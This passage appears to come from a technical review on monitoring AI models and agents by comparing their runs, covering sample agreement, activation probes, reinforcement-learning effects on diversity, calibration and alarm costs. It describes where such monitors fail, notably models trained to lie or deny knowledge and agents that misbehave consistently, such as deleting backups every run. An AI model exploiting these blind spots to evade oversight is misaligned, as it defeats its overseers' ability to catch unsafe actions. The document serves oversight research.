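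*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) avoided the problem by giving agents tools that only searched and read a fixed set of documents. Mehta notes that a database changed by earlier runs would break the assumption that runs are independent. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, averaging 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question. Their accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% where they used four or more.

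The best measure of variation for each model predicted failures with an AUROC between 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Question difficulty explained part of this link. After Mehta controlled for it, the link remained significant for every model except Claude, which had few inconsistent questions. Claude's errors were also the hardest to catch, because 61% were on questions where it used at most two sequences, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B.

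Harmless differences add up over a long task. If two runs choose the same action at each step with probability 0.95, they match over 20 steps only 36% of the time. Hägele and colleagues also found that variance accounted for a larger share of the error when coding agents took more actions. A monitor that required identical sequences would flag many good runs, so researchers have tried looser comparisons.

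*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several measures of consistency between an agent's runs on tasks such as customer service for an airline. One measure divides the number of tools used in both runs by the number used in either. If the agent lists and deletes files in one run, and lists, compresses and deletes them in another, the similarity is 2/3. Another uses a separate model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. These two generally did best among the measures of consistency, and consistency often predicted success better than token probabilities or the model's own assessment. But no approach was reliable for every model and task, and with only 50 to 200 tasks per set, many of the differences were uncertain.

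*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, in 1,140 runs by six models, agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments, the details they pass to a tool. Differences in the tools or their order predicted failure, while differences in the arguments did not. A monitor for task failure can therefore ignore much of the variation in arguments. A safety monitor still needs to compare them, because the same tool may delete temporary files or the backups, depending on the argument.

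Agents can also fail consistently. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on the Toolathlon benchmark, 22.5% of model-task combinations had both successful and failed runs. In the other 77.5%, the runs all succeeded or all failed, so comparing success across runs could not reveal the failures. All these studies measure task success, which an agent can achieve by unsafe means.

### Monitors that need only one run

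A monitor that judges a single run does not need a copy of the environment, and it can in principle detect behavior that never varies. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) at Brown University tested whether such monitors can use a reasoning chain to predict the safety of the final response to a harmful request. Some monitors used the text of the chain, and another, a probe, used the model's activations at the end of each sentence.

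The table gives the results for s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on three sets of harmful requests. F1 here measures how well a monitor identifies the safe responses, which were the minority.

| Monitor | F1, StrongReject | F1, SORRY-Bench | F1, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the chain | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Classifier trained on the text | 44 | 32 | 65 |
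| Probe on activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |

A chain's text can mislead because it may call a request illegal and still lead to an answer that helps with it. Seven graduate students who read the chains also did worse than the probe on a set of 60 examples. The probe's advantage was less consistent on two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The probe still had the highest F1 on both, but one text-based method had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve on one model and a clearly larger one on the other.

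The probe could also make predictions before the reasoning ended. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before the chain began to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that reliable predictions need about half of the chain. The starting value suggests that much of the information comes from the request. An early warning would let an operator stop an unsafe response before the model writes it, whereas comparing final answers requires several finished runs.

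Chan and colleagues did not test disagreement as a monitor, so their results do not show whether it works better than their probe on the same requests. The probe can flag a request that the model answers every time, which disagreement cannot do. But it needs access to the model's activations and labeled examples, though as few as 50 examples were enough to make it useful. The experiments covered only refusals, in models that had received no further safety training after learning to reason. A probe may not carry over to other kinds of misbehavior. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, detectors that used activations did much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie.

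## What reinforcement learning does to disagreement

A monitor that compares samples works only if the samples can differ. Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check and tends to make a model's samples more alike. This is harmful only when the samples converge on wrong answers, and the danger is greatest when developers use agreement itself as the reward.

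### How rewards concentrate probability

In each round of RLVR, the model writes a group of samples for the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The update makes samples with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A widely used version called GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

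In a simplified model, each possible answer has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Without GRPO's division, one update is

change in an answer's score = η × (its share of the samples) × (its reward − average reward),

where η is the step size. Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, A is right, and ten samples split 5–3–2. The average reward is 0.5. With η = 1, A's score rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while B's falls by 0.15 and C's by 0.10. The table continues the calculation, assuming that every group splits exactly in proportion to the probabilities.

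| Updates | A | B | C | Entropy | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 59% | 24% | 17% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 83% | 9% | 7% | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 92% | 4% | 4% | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Entropy doesn't always fall at first. If C were the right answer, the first update would take probability from A and raise the entropy to 1.06. This fits a result by Cui and colleagues (2025), summarized in *SCARL* (Ke, Zhou and Wu, 2026), that entropy falls when responses that are already likely also tend to earn higher rewards. If no sample in a group is right, all rewards equal the average and nothing changes.

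The same arithmetic applies to different chains that reach the right answer. Suppose two right chains have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and wrong chains make up the rest. The average reward is 0.6, so the scores of the right chains rise by 0.16 and 0.08. The more common chain gains more, so the ratio of their probabilities grows from 2 to about 2.2. The ratio stops growing once every sample is right. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state a stronger result, that any optimal solution puts all its probability on one chain. But a model that divides its probability among several right chains also earns the full reward, so a collapse of reasoning styles is possible but not required.

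### Evidence that samples become less varied

Researchers often measure the loss of variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is 97%. If training raises the chance to 95% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 47.5% while pass@32 falls to 50%.

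Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, giving each the same number of attempts. The trained models' advantage often shrank, according to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). This suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Tu and colleagues also cite exceptions, including one in which long training, with periodic resets and a limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, led to solutions that did not appear in samples from the original model.

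Experiments by Ke and colleagues qualify the result further. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with nine forms of RLVR and sampled 32 attempts at each problem in five sets of math problems. Average pass@32 rose from 54.5% before training to 66.0% with GRPO and 67.1% with a refinement of it called DAPO. On one set it barely changed, from 56.3% to 56.4% with GRPO, while on the 2024 AIME competition it rose from 25.9% to 44.6%. These figures somewhat overstate the trained models' performance, because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its average on the same problems. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal rare solutions that training has removed. Still, training in these experiments reduced the number of distinct answers per question without reducing the average share of problems solved within 32 attempts.

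Answers can converge while the reasoning stays varied. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained small models on only eight math problems and used another model to group responses with similar reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 updates, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. By then Llama was almost always right on the eight problems, but its reasoning remained more varied than Qwen's. Llama also improved less on new problems, gaining 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500 compared with Qwen's 29.7.

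Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as memorization. When they counted only responses whose reasoning supported the answer, Llama's advantage in variety disappeared. A monitor that compares chains could therefore find healthy variety in a model whose answers no longer depend on the chains.

### Confidence after training

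Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math problems and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while accuracy over five sets of problems rose only from 49.0% to 60.4%. If about 40% of answers are wrong and average confidence is 0.98, the wrong answers must average at least 0.95, even if every right answer has a confidence of 1.

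Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of such mismatches. Researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A positive version, PCE, uses only groups where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Qwen3-8B, average of five math sets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
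| ECE, token confidence | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| PCE, token confidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC, token confidence | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| PCE, stated confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE improved because accuracy rose toward the high confidence. PCE for token confidence got worse, but PCE for stated confidence improved, so the direction of the change depends on the measure. (Under the formula in the paper, PCE could never exceed ECE. The researchers probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone.)

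AUROC, which matters more for an alarm, fell for both kinds of confidence. But on each of three sets of coding problems, GRPO raised AUROC, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788, even though PCE also rose. Training can thus make a model more overconfident while making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, found a more severe loss in how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on math problems with numerical answers. After ordinary RLVR, the AUROC of stated confidence on new problems of this kind fell from 0.644 to 0.502 for the smaller model and from 0.609 to 0.528 for the larger. The smaller model's ECE of 0.211 matched its error rate of 21.1%, as expected if it stated 100% confidence nearly every time.

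Reinforcement learning may not cause most of the change. Tu and colleagues compared models from different training stages on factual questions. Their table reports accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) only for questions that all the compared models attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to follow instructions | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
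| Same size, trained to imitate reasoning chains | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Same size, trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, trained to follow instructions | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In the Qwen models, nearly all of the drop in unattempted questions had already appeared with imitation training. In the DeepSeek pair, calibration improved. The comparison doesn't measure how much samples vary, but it shows why a difference between an ordinary model and a reasoning model is weak evidence about RLVR in particular.

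Both kinds of confidence differ from agreement among samples. Samples are less likely to differ when token probabilities are near 1, but the relationship is weak. In Bahuguna's experiments, models were almost certain of the answer token even in samples that contradicted the majority answer.

### Training on agreement itself

Developers who have no answer key can use a vote instead. The model answers a question many times, and every sample that matches the most common answer gets a reward of 1. In the three-answer example, the table of updates stays the same as long as A leads every vote, even if A is wrong.

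*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 samples for each of 16 problems per update. At its peak, training on voted answers roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three competitions it had not trained on. It matched training on true answers with two of the three training sets, and reached 75% of that method's final accuracy with the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed.

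As accuracy fell, the agreement reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the problem. This is optimal under the reward, because a model that answers 0 to every question always earns the maximum. A monitor comparing only the final answers would find perfect agreement and miss the extreme disagreement in the text before them.

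Training can damage a monitor even when accuracy stays high. When Shafayat and colleagues used the 30 problems of one competition for both training and testing, accuracy stayed high, but the model's samples ended up all giving the same answer on nearly every problem. Agreement could no longer separate the problems it got right from those it got wrong. They suggest that training stopped at that point because all samples earned the same reward, which left nothing to reinforce.

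Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared training on voted answers with training on true answers for the same competition, also using the test problems for training. With voting, agreement rose much faster, and accuracy leveled off around update 125, after agreement had reached its ceiling. Qwen2.5-7B ended at 22.1% accuracy with voting, compared with 62.7% with true answers.

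The early gains also depend on the model. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialized in mathematics improved with voting. Qwen2.5-3B gained for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 updates as its outputs converged.

### How a wrong majority locks in

Luck in the first few votes can decide which answer takes over. Suppose the right answer A has a probability of 45%, B has 40% and C has 15%. A group of eight samples might still contain three A's, four B's and one C, in which case B gets the reward. With η = 1, the update raises B to 50% and lowers A to 36%, so B is now likely to win the next vote too. Real updates are much smaller, so B usually needs several such groups to overtake A.

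Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the odds. If two answers lead with nearly equal scores and each answer's score moves separately, then for small steps

chance that the runner-up wins ≈ P(Z > gap / (σ√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two scores, and σ measures the noise of the votes. Smaller updates reduce the influence of luck and favor the initial leader, whether it is right or wrong.

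The experiment used three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and 500 ten-option questions, and counted a question as locked once one option reached 95%. In the sets of questions where training continued for 300 updates, the models did not change their answer on any of the 1,792 locked questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially favored a wrong answer, with the right one second, on 113 of the 500 questions, so luck could lead it to the right answer as well as away from it.

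The simple formula predicted the winners poorly because all answers depend on the same weights, so a change to one also moves the others. A simulation that included these links did better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes, lowering the Brier score by 0.057 to 0.084 in several models and settings. Questions also affected one another. The answer that led at the start won 68% of the time when 64 questions shared one training run and 83% when each question had its own. The experiments covered only single-letter answers, so the odds may differ when a long reasoning chain comes before the answer.

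### Why the reward stops working as an alarm

A model can become more accurate through voting while agreement among its samples becomes useless. Suppose it answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, 80% of its samples give the right answer. On the other 40, 50% give the same wrong answer and 20% give the right one. A single sample is right 56% of the time, and the level of agreement perfectly separates the questions where the most common answer is right from those where it is wrong.

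If training makes the model always give the answer it previously gave most often to each question, the accuracy of a single run rises to 60%. The same change raises agreement to 1.0 on every question, so agreement's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Before training, agreement was informative because samples usually matched only when the model had learned the answer. Rewarding agreement encourages matching samples whether or not the model has learned the answer. Scoring samples against the true answers prevents this on the training questions, because a wrong answer becomes less likely even if every other sample repeats it.

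The same problem would arise with actions. If a developer penalized an agent for acting inconsistently, an agent that deleted the backups in every run would score as well as one that always deleted temporary files. Choosing the model version that raises the fewest alarms also favors consistency, though more weakly. Developers who want to use disagreement as a monitor should therefore not train or select models on it.

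### Why agreement can survive ordinary RLVR

In three reasoning models, Del and colleagues found that agreement predicted correctness best in mathematics, where RLVR is especially common. This suggests that RLVR does not destroy the signal in general, since agreement should then work worst in mathematics.

The update rule suggests why RLVR could make agreement a better predictor of correctness. RLVR pushes samples toward the right answer on questions the model sometimes gets right, but gives no direct push toward any answer on questions it never gets right, because all the rewards are equal. Right answers therefore become more consistent, while answers to unsolved questions can stay scattered. However, what the model learns from other questions can still make its wrong answers more consistent, so the net effect has to be measured.

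Longer chains may also counteract the narrowing. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer.

This evidence is indirect. Del and colleagues did not test the same models before RLVR, and agreement might work well in mathematics for other reasons, such as the large number of possible wrong answers. A direct test would be to save copies of a model at regular points in training and measure the AUROC of agreement for each copy on questions outside the training set. The training studies described here measured agreement, entropy or confidence, but none measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones.

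### Keeping the samples varied

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse in training by vote. One was to stop early, using a small set of problems with known answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test set, so any of them could be used to decide when to stop. Another was to take the votes once from the original model and keep them fixed, which gave similar accuracy and stable training. They also trained only on the third of the problems with the highest initial agreement, which avoided the collapse for three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as training on true answers for the full set. None of these methods corrects a majority answer that is wrong at the start.

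A bonus for rare answers counteracts the narrowing more directly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives each sample an extra reward of c × ln(G/N), where G is the size of the group and N is the number of samples with the same answer. Near collapse, a group of eight contains seven copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer earns 1 + c ln(8/7) and the other earns c ln 8. The rare answer therefore earns more only if c ln 7 > 1, which requires c > 0.514.

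They tested this on 128 math problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, one answer came to make up at least 95% of the samples on 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess. With the bonus at c = 0.6, this happened on less than 2%. But when they added the same bonus after GRPO's division by the standard deviation instead of before it, it still happened on 62% to 77%.

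| Result after training by vote | No bonus | Bonus, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 32 samples right | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Single sample right | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Right answer chosen by a separate scoring model | 52.6% | 56.9% |

Before training, a single sample was right 35.4% of the time, so the bonus prevented nearly all of the gain in single-sample accuracy. The separate model was right 60.3% of the time when it chose among samples from the untrained model, more often than after either kind of training. Hwang and Hwang prove for a single question that a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change their order. Such a bonus can keep the right answer available but cannot move it ahead of a wrong one.

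The bonus also creates disagreement whether or not the leading answer is right, much like adding random noise to an underdispersed weather ensemble. Yang and colleagues instead gave less weight to questions with very few distinct answers. Together with a better voting rule, this raised average accuracy on three sets from 51.6% to about 53.8%, far below the 78.7% they reached with true answers.

Other methods preserve variety while training on true answers. Ordinary GRPO gives a correct response the same reward whether the model writes it often or rarely. Ke and colleagues give more weight to correct responses to which the model assigned low probability and to wrong responses to which it assigned high probability. Adding this weighting to DAPO raised pass@32 from 67.1% to 69.5%. The weighting improved 14 of 16 combinations of model and training method, and the average gain over all 16 was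 one point. It also kept entropy higher and widened the gap in confidence between correct and wrong responses, which is encouraging for a monitor.

A similar method had mixed results. *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported that it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.5% with DAPO to 56.7%. When Ke and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@32 was 59.9%, lower than with any other method they tested. The two studies differ in model, training problems and measure, and Ke and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. But the contrast shows that a gain in accuracy on one model does not guarantee variety on another.

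### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues (2025), uses the reward

correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. If a model's answer is right 70% of the time, it loses least on average by stating 0.7. Unlike a reward for agreement, this one penalizes a confident wrong answer even if every sample repeats it.

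The goals of accuracy and calibration can interfere with each other. In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Ma and colleagues' own method rewards correctness only on the reasoning and answer tokens, and calibration only on the tokens that state the confidence. It reached an ECE of 0.128 with an average accuracy of 60.8%, about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO.

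The model is trained to state a confidence based on both whether its answer is right and the share of right answers in the group of sampled runs. It thus learns to give, in one run, part of the information a developer would otherwise need many runs and an answer key to get.

Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The target for the first statement is the group's success rate, and the target for the second is whether the answer is right. The table compares the second statement with ordinary RLVR for the 30-billion-parameter model. Only the first problem set in the table resembles the training problems.

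| Test set | ECE, RLVR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math with numerical answers | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.528 | 0.797 |
| GPQA, science | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.503 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.509 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.506 | 0.673 |

Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on every set. The smaller model did less well on GPQA, with an AUROC of 0.585. Both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where they answered about 5% of questions correctly.

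These methods correct a model's stated confidence, but it is unclear whether they also improve agreement. They also depend on a program that can check the answers. To extend them to misbehavior, developers would need equally reliable labels for deception and unsafe actions, because learning to state the chance of a wrong answer does not teach a model to state the chance that it will do something unsafe, such as deleting backups.

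## Turning disagreement into an alarm: calibration, thresholds and cost

To act on an agreement score, an operator needs to know how often the model fails at each level of agreement. Measuring this requires labeled cases, which are plentiful for wrong answers but scarce for deception. The operator also has to work out how many false alarms people can check and how many extra runs to pay for.

### From a score to a probability

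A developer could draw ten samples on each of 1,000 questions with known answers, group the questions by how many samples agree, and count the wrong majority answers in each group.

| Agreement | Questions | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| 0.5 or less | 80 | 56 | 70% |

For a new question of the same kind, the developer can look up the failure rate of its group. If ten answers match, the estimated chance of error is then 5% rather than zero.

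Small groups give noisy rates, so statisticians often fit a curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises, and it merges neighboring groups that break this order. Other methods adjust the log-odds of the score s, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)). Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give two of them:

temperature scaling: corrected score = σ(logit(s)/T),

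Platt scaling: corrected score = σ(a × logit(s) + b).

σ turns log-odds into a probability, and labeled cases determine T, a and b. This T is not the sampling temperature. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), isotonic regression and Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of several confidence scores by 39% to 93% on mathematics questions.

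The log-odds methods work poorly when samples are unanimous, because a score of 1 has infinite log-odds and no value of T can lower it. The developer can replace the 1 with a number just below it, but the corrected probability then depends on the number chosen. Grouping and isotonic regression avoid this problem.

### How forecasters correct spread

Kolczynski and colleagues use a similar procedure for weather, called linear variance calibration. They group past forecasts by ensemble variance and fit a straight line to the error variance of the groups. For winds near the ground in a US ensemble, the line was

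expected error variance = 3.007 + 0.502 × ensemble variance.

An ensemble variance of 4 therefore corresponds to an error variance of about 5. If all members agreed exactly, the expected error variance would still be 3, so a forecaster who uses the line never treats agreement as certainty. The constants changed substantially with the length of the forecast, so each length needs its own fit.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, correct the forecast and its uncertainty together. Their forecast is a normal distribution,

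N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²),

where X₁ to Xₘ are the members' forecasts and S² is their variance. The constants a and b₁ to bₘ correct bias and give more weight to the more useful members, while c and d turn spread into expected error. If spread says nothing about error, d falls to about zero and the uncertainty becomes constant. This happened in one 40-day training period, when the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 over the whole half-year.

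For sea-level pressure, the method improved the main score by 16% over an ensemble corrected only for bias. ECMWF, the European forecasting center, later tested several methods and got the best results with this one for every weather variable it tried. But Hopson's results show that correction can remove some of the information in how the spread varies.

Agreement scores have no equivalent of the bias correction. Recalibration can lower the confidence in a repeated wrong answer, but it can't supply the right answer.

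### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Recalibration changes each case's score but not the order in which cases rank. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged. In the table above, the 30 wrong unanimous answers get the same 5% estimated chance of error as the 570 right ones.

A calibrated probability may also be of little use. Nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers in Ding's data were wrong, so recalibration would give them only about a 52% chance of being correct, which is too low to accept them unchecked.

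The problem is worse for rare misbehavior. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a score can have near-zero calibration error if it always predicts the overall average. If 1 task in 1,000 involves misbehavior, a monitor that assigns every task a 0.1% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tasks involve misbehavior.

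Recalibration can make decisions worse if the threshold stays the same. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted any answer with a score of at least 0.5. Platt scaling pushed many scores below that threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

Some methods try to calibrate confidence without labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) fitted token probabilities to whether another run gave the same answer. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, average calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.069, while AUROC stayed near 0.65. They acknowledge that the corrected score inherits any error the model makes consistently.

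No method can rule out that failure without labels or further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical situations in which all the unlabeled data are identical, but the model is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method must give the same probability in both, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

### When the model or the task changes

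A correction is fitted to one model on one kind of task. Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections carry over to other tasks, using eight small models that rated answers to eight kinds of task. Platt scaling fitted on one task made the probabilities on another worse in 34% of cases. When they fitted it to 16 labeled answers from the new task instead, this fell to 12%. For temperature scaling, which has only one constant to fit, the figures were 13% and 9%. The models stated these probabilities themselves, so corrections to agreement scores might carry over better or worse.

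Changing one setting can make a correction fail. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning turned on and off. Answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but less likely to be right with reasoning on. A correction fitted with reasoning off would therefore give the most trust to the least reliable answers once reasoning was turned on.

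Weather models have the same limitation. Hacker and Baumhefner, in *Flow-Dependent Calibration of Ensemble Spread Using Forecast Spectra*, designed a correction for models that smooth out small-scale weather too strongly. The correction restored the right spread in a model with only that fault, but not in one that also had other errors.

### The supply of labels

Forecasters can keep refitting because new weather observations provide new labels. Gneiting and colleagues' ensemble ran on 102 days in the first half of 2000, which gave 16,015 observations of pressure and 56,489 of temperature to compare with its forecasts. Each day they refitted the constants to the 40 most recent days available. Forecasts were less accurate when fitted to fewer than 30 days, and accuracy slowly declined beyond 45 days, probably because the models' biases change with the seasons.

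Researchers have no such supply of labels for deception. Yet, as Smith and colleagues point out, researchers need evidence that a detector works before taking costly steps such as pausing a model's deployment. If misbehavior occurs in 1 in 1,000 tasks, finding 50 cases means checking about 50,000 random tasks, even with a perfect judge. If the alarm caught 35 of those 50, the estimated catch rate of 70% would still have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

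Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, even for ordinary questions.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 involves misbehavior, and that an alarm catches 70% of these tasks while flagging 10% of harmless ones. Among a million tasks, it catches 700 of the 1,000 bad ones and flags 99,900 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The share of real alarms is

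700 / (700 + 99,900) = 0.7%.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the probability that the task is bad rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless tasks, 88% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that measures such as F1 are a poor guide to performance in real use because they depend on how common misuse is in the test.

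The benchmark instead starts from the number of cases people can review. It cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which reviewers could examine only 2% of an agent's runs. The alarm above flags five times that many. An operator can raise the threshold until the alarm flags 2% of ordinary tasks, which takes almost no labels because nearly all ordinary tasks are harmless. The operator still needs labels to measure how much misbehavior the alarm catches at that threshold.

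Some monitors cannot meet such a limit at any threshold. If a monitor draws two samples per task and they differ on 10% of harmless tasks, the operator can either flag all of those tasks or flag nothing. Drawing more samples gives the operator more thresholds to choose from.

### Adding a second check

A follow-up check on the flagged tasks can remove most false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) states that if the two checks make their errors independently, their catch rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. Suppose the first check flags 70% of misbehavior and 10% of harmless tasks, and the follow-up check confirms 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. The combined system then catches 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of misbehavior and flags 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% of harmless tasks.

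The follow-up check's independence from the original verdict matters a great deal. The next table shows what happens to the million tasks if the check sometimes just repeats that verdict.

| Original verdict repeated | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 10% of the time | 637 | 10,889 | 5.5% |
| 50% of the time | 665 | 50,450 | 1.3% |
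| Always | 700 | 99,900 | 0.7% |

Drawing ten more samples from the same model is a poor way to follow up an alarm, because a task with several good solutions will produce disagreement again. *Agentic Security* recommends a check that differs in some important way, such as by using another kind of evidence, a fixed rule or a model from another provider, though such models often share errors. For the agent that frees disk space, the rule could flag any command that touches the backup folder.

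### The cost of sampling

Drawing K samples multiplies the computing cost by about K. An operator can save most of this by running a cheaper check on every task and drawing extra samples only where it raises a flag. If the cheaper check costs a fraction c of one run and flags a share f of tasks, the average cost per task, in runs, is

1 + c + f × (K − 1).

Suppose the check that needs less compute uses 2% as much as a run, catches 70% of misbehavior and flags 10% of harmless tasks. Suppose too that disagreement among ten samples has the same error rates, and that the two methods' errors are independent.

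| Plan for a million tasks | Runs | Misbehavior caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples for every task | 10 million | 700 | 99,900 |
| Ten samples only for flagged tasks | 1.9 million | 490 | 9,990 |

The selective plan costs about a fifth as much and raises a tenth of the false alarms, but misses 210 more bad tasks. It is also dangerous if the system dismisses a flag whenever the samples agree. For example, a check that reads a single run can catch an agent that deletes the backups every time, but the system would then clear the agent because all ten samples show the same deletion. Disagreement can help decide which flagged cases people look at first, but agreement should not cancel a flag.

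The number of samples can also vary by task. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes drawing a small pilot batch and using it to decide how many more samples each question needs.

Another option is to predict agreement from a single run. Zollo and colleagues trained a small model to do this from the reasoning model's activations, using as few as 800 runs in total on 400 questions. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.685, or 0.708 with more training samples per question, compared with 0.836 for measuring agreement directly with 100 samples. The prediction adds almost no computation in use but is a much weaker indicator of correctness. A compromise is to combine agreement with stated confidence, which Del and colleagues found effective with only two samples.

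### Testing an alarm before relying on it

A developer should test the alarm separately on honest errors, deception and unsafe actions, since success on one is little evidence of success on the others. Questions with an answer key are enough to test for honest errors. Testing for unsafe actions requires a judge whose own mistakes the developer has measured. For deception, the best available cases are models trained to hide something known and runs in which the intent to deceive is explicit in the chain. In each test, the developer should set the threshold using separate data and report the catch rate at the false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle.

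The developer should report results for unanimous cases separately, because a good average can hide a complete failure on them. Random audits are a slow way to get these results. If the alarm in the example flags every task on which samples differ, the 899,400 unflagged tasks are all unanimous, and 300 of them involve misbehavior. An auditor would have to label about 3,000 unflagged tasks to expect to find one that involves misbehavior. The developer should therefore add cases of misbehavior built to be consistent across samples, such as Cooney and colleagues' models trained to deny what they know, and report how many the alarm catches, even if it catches none.

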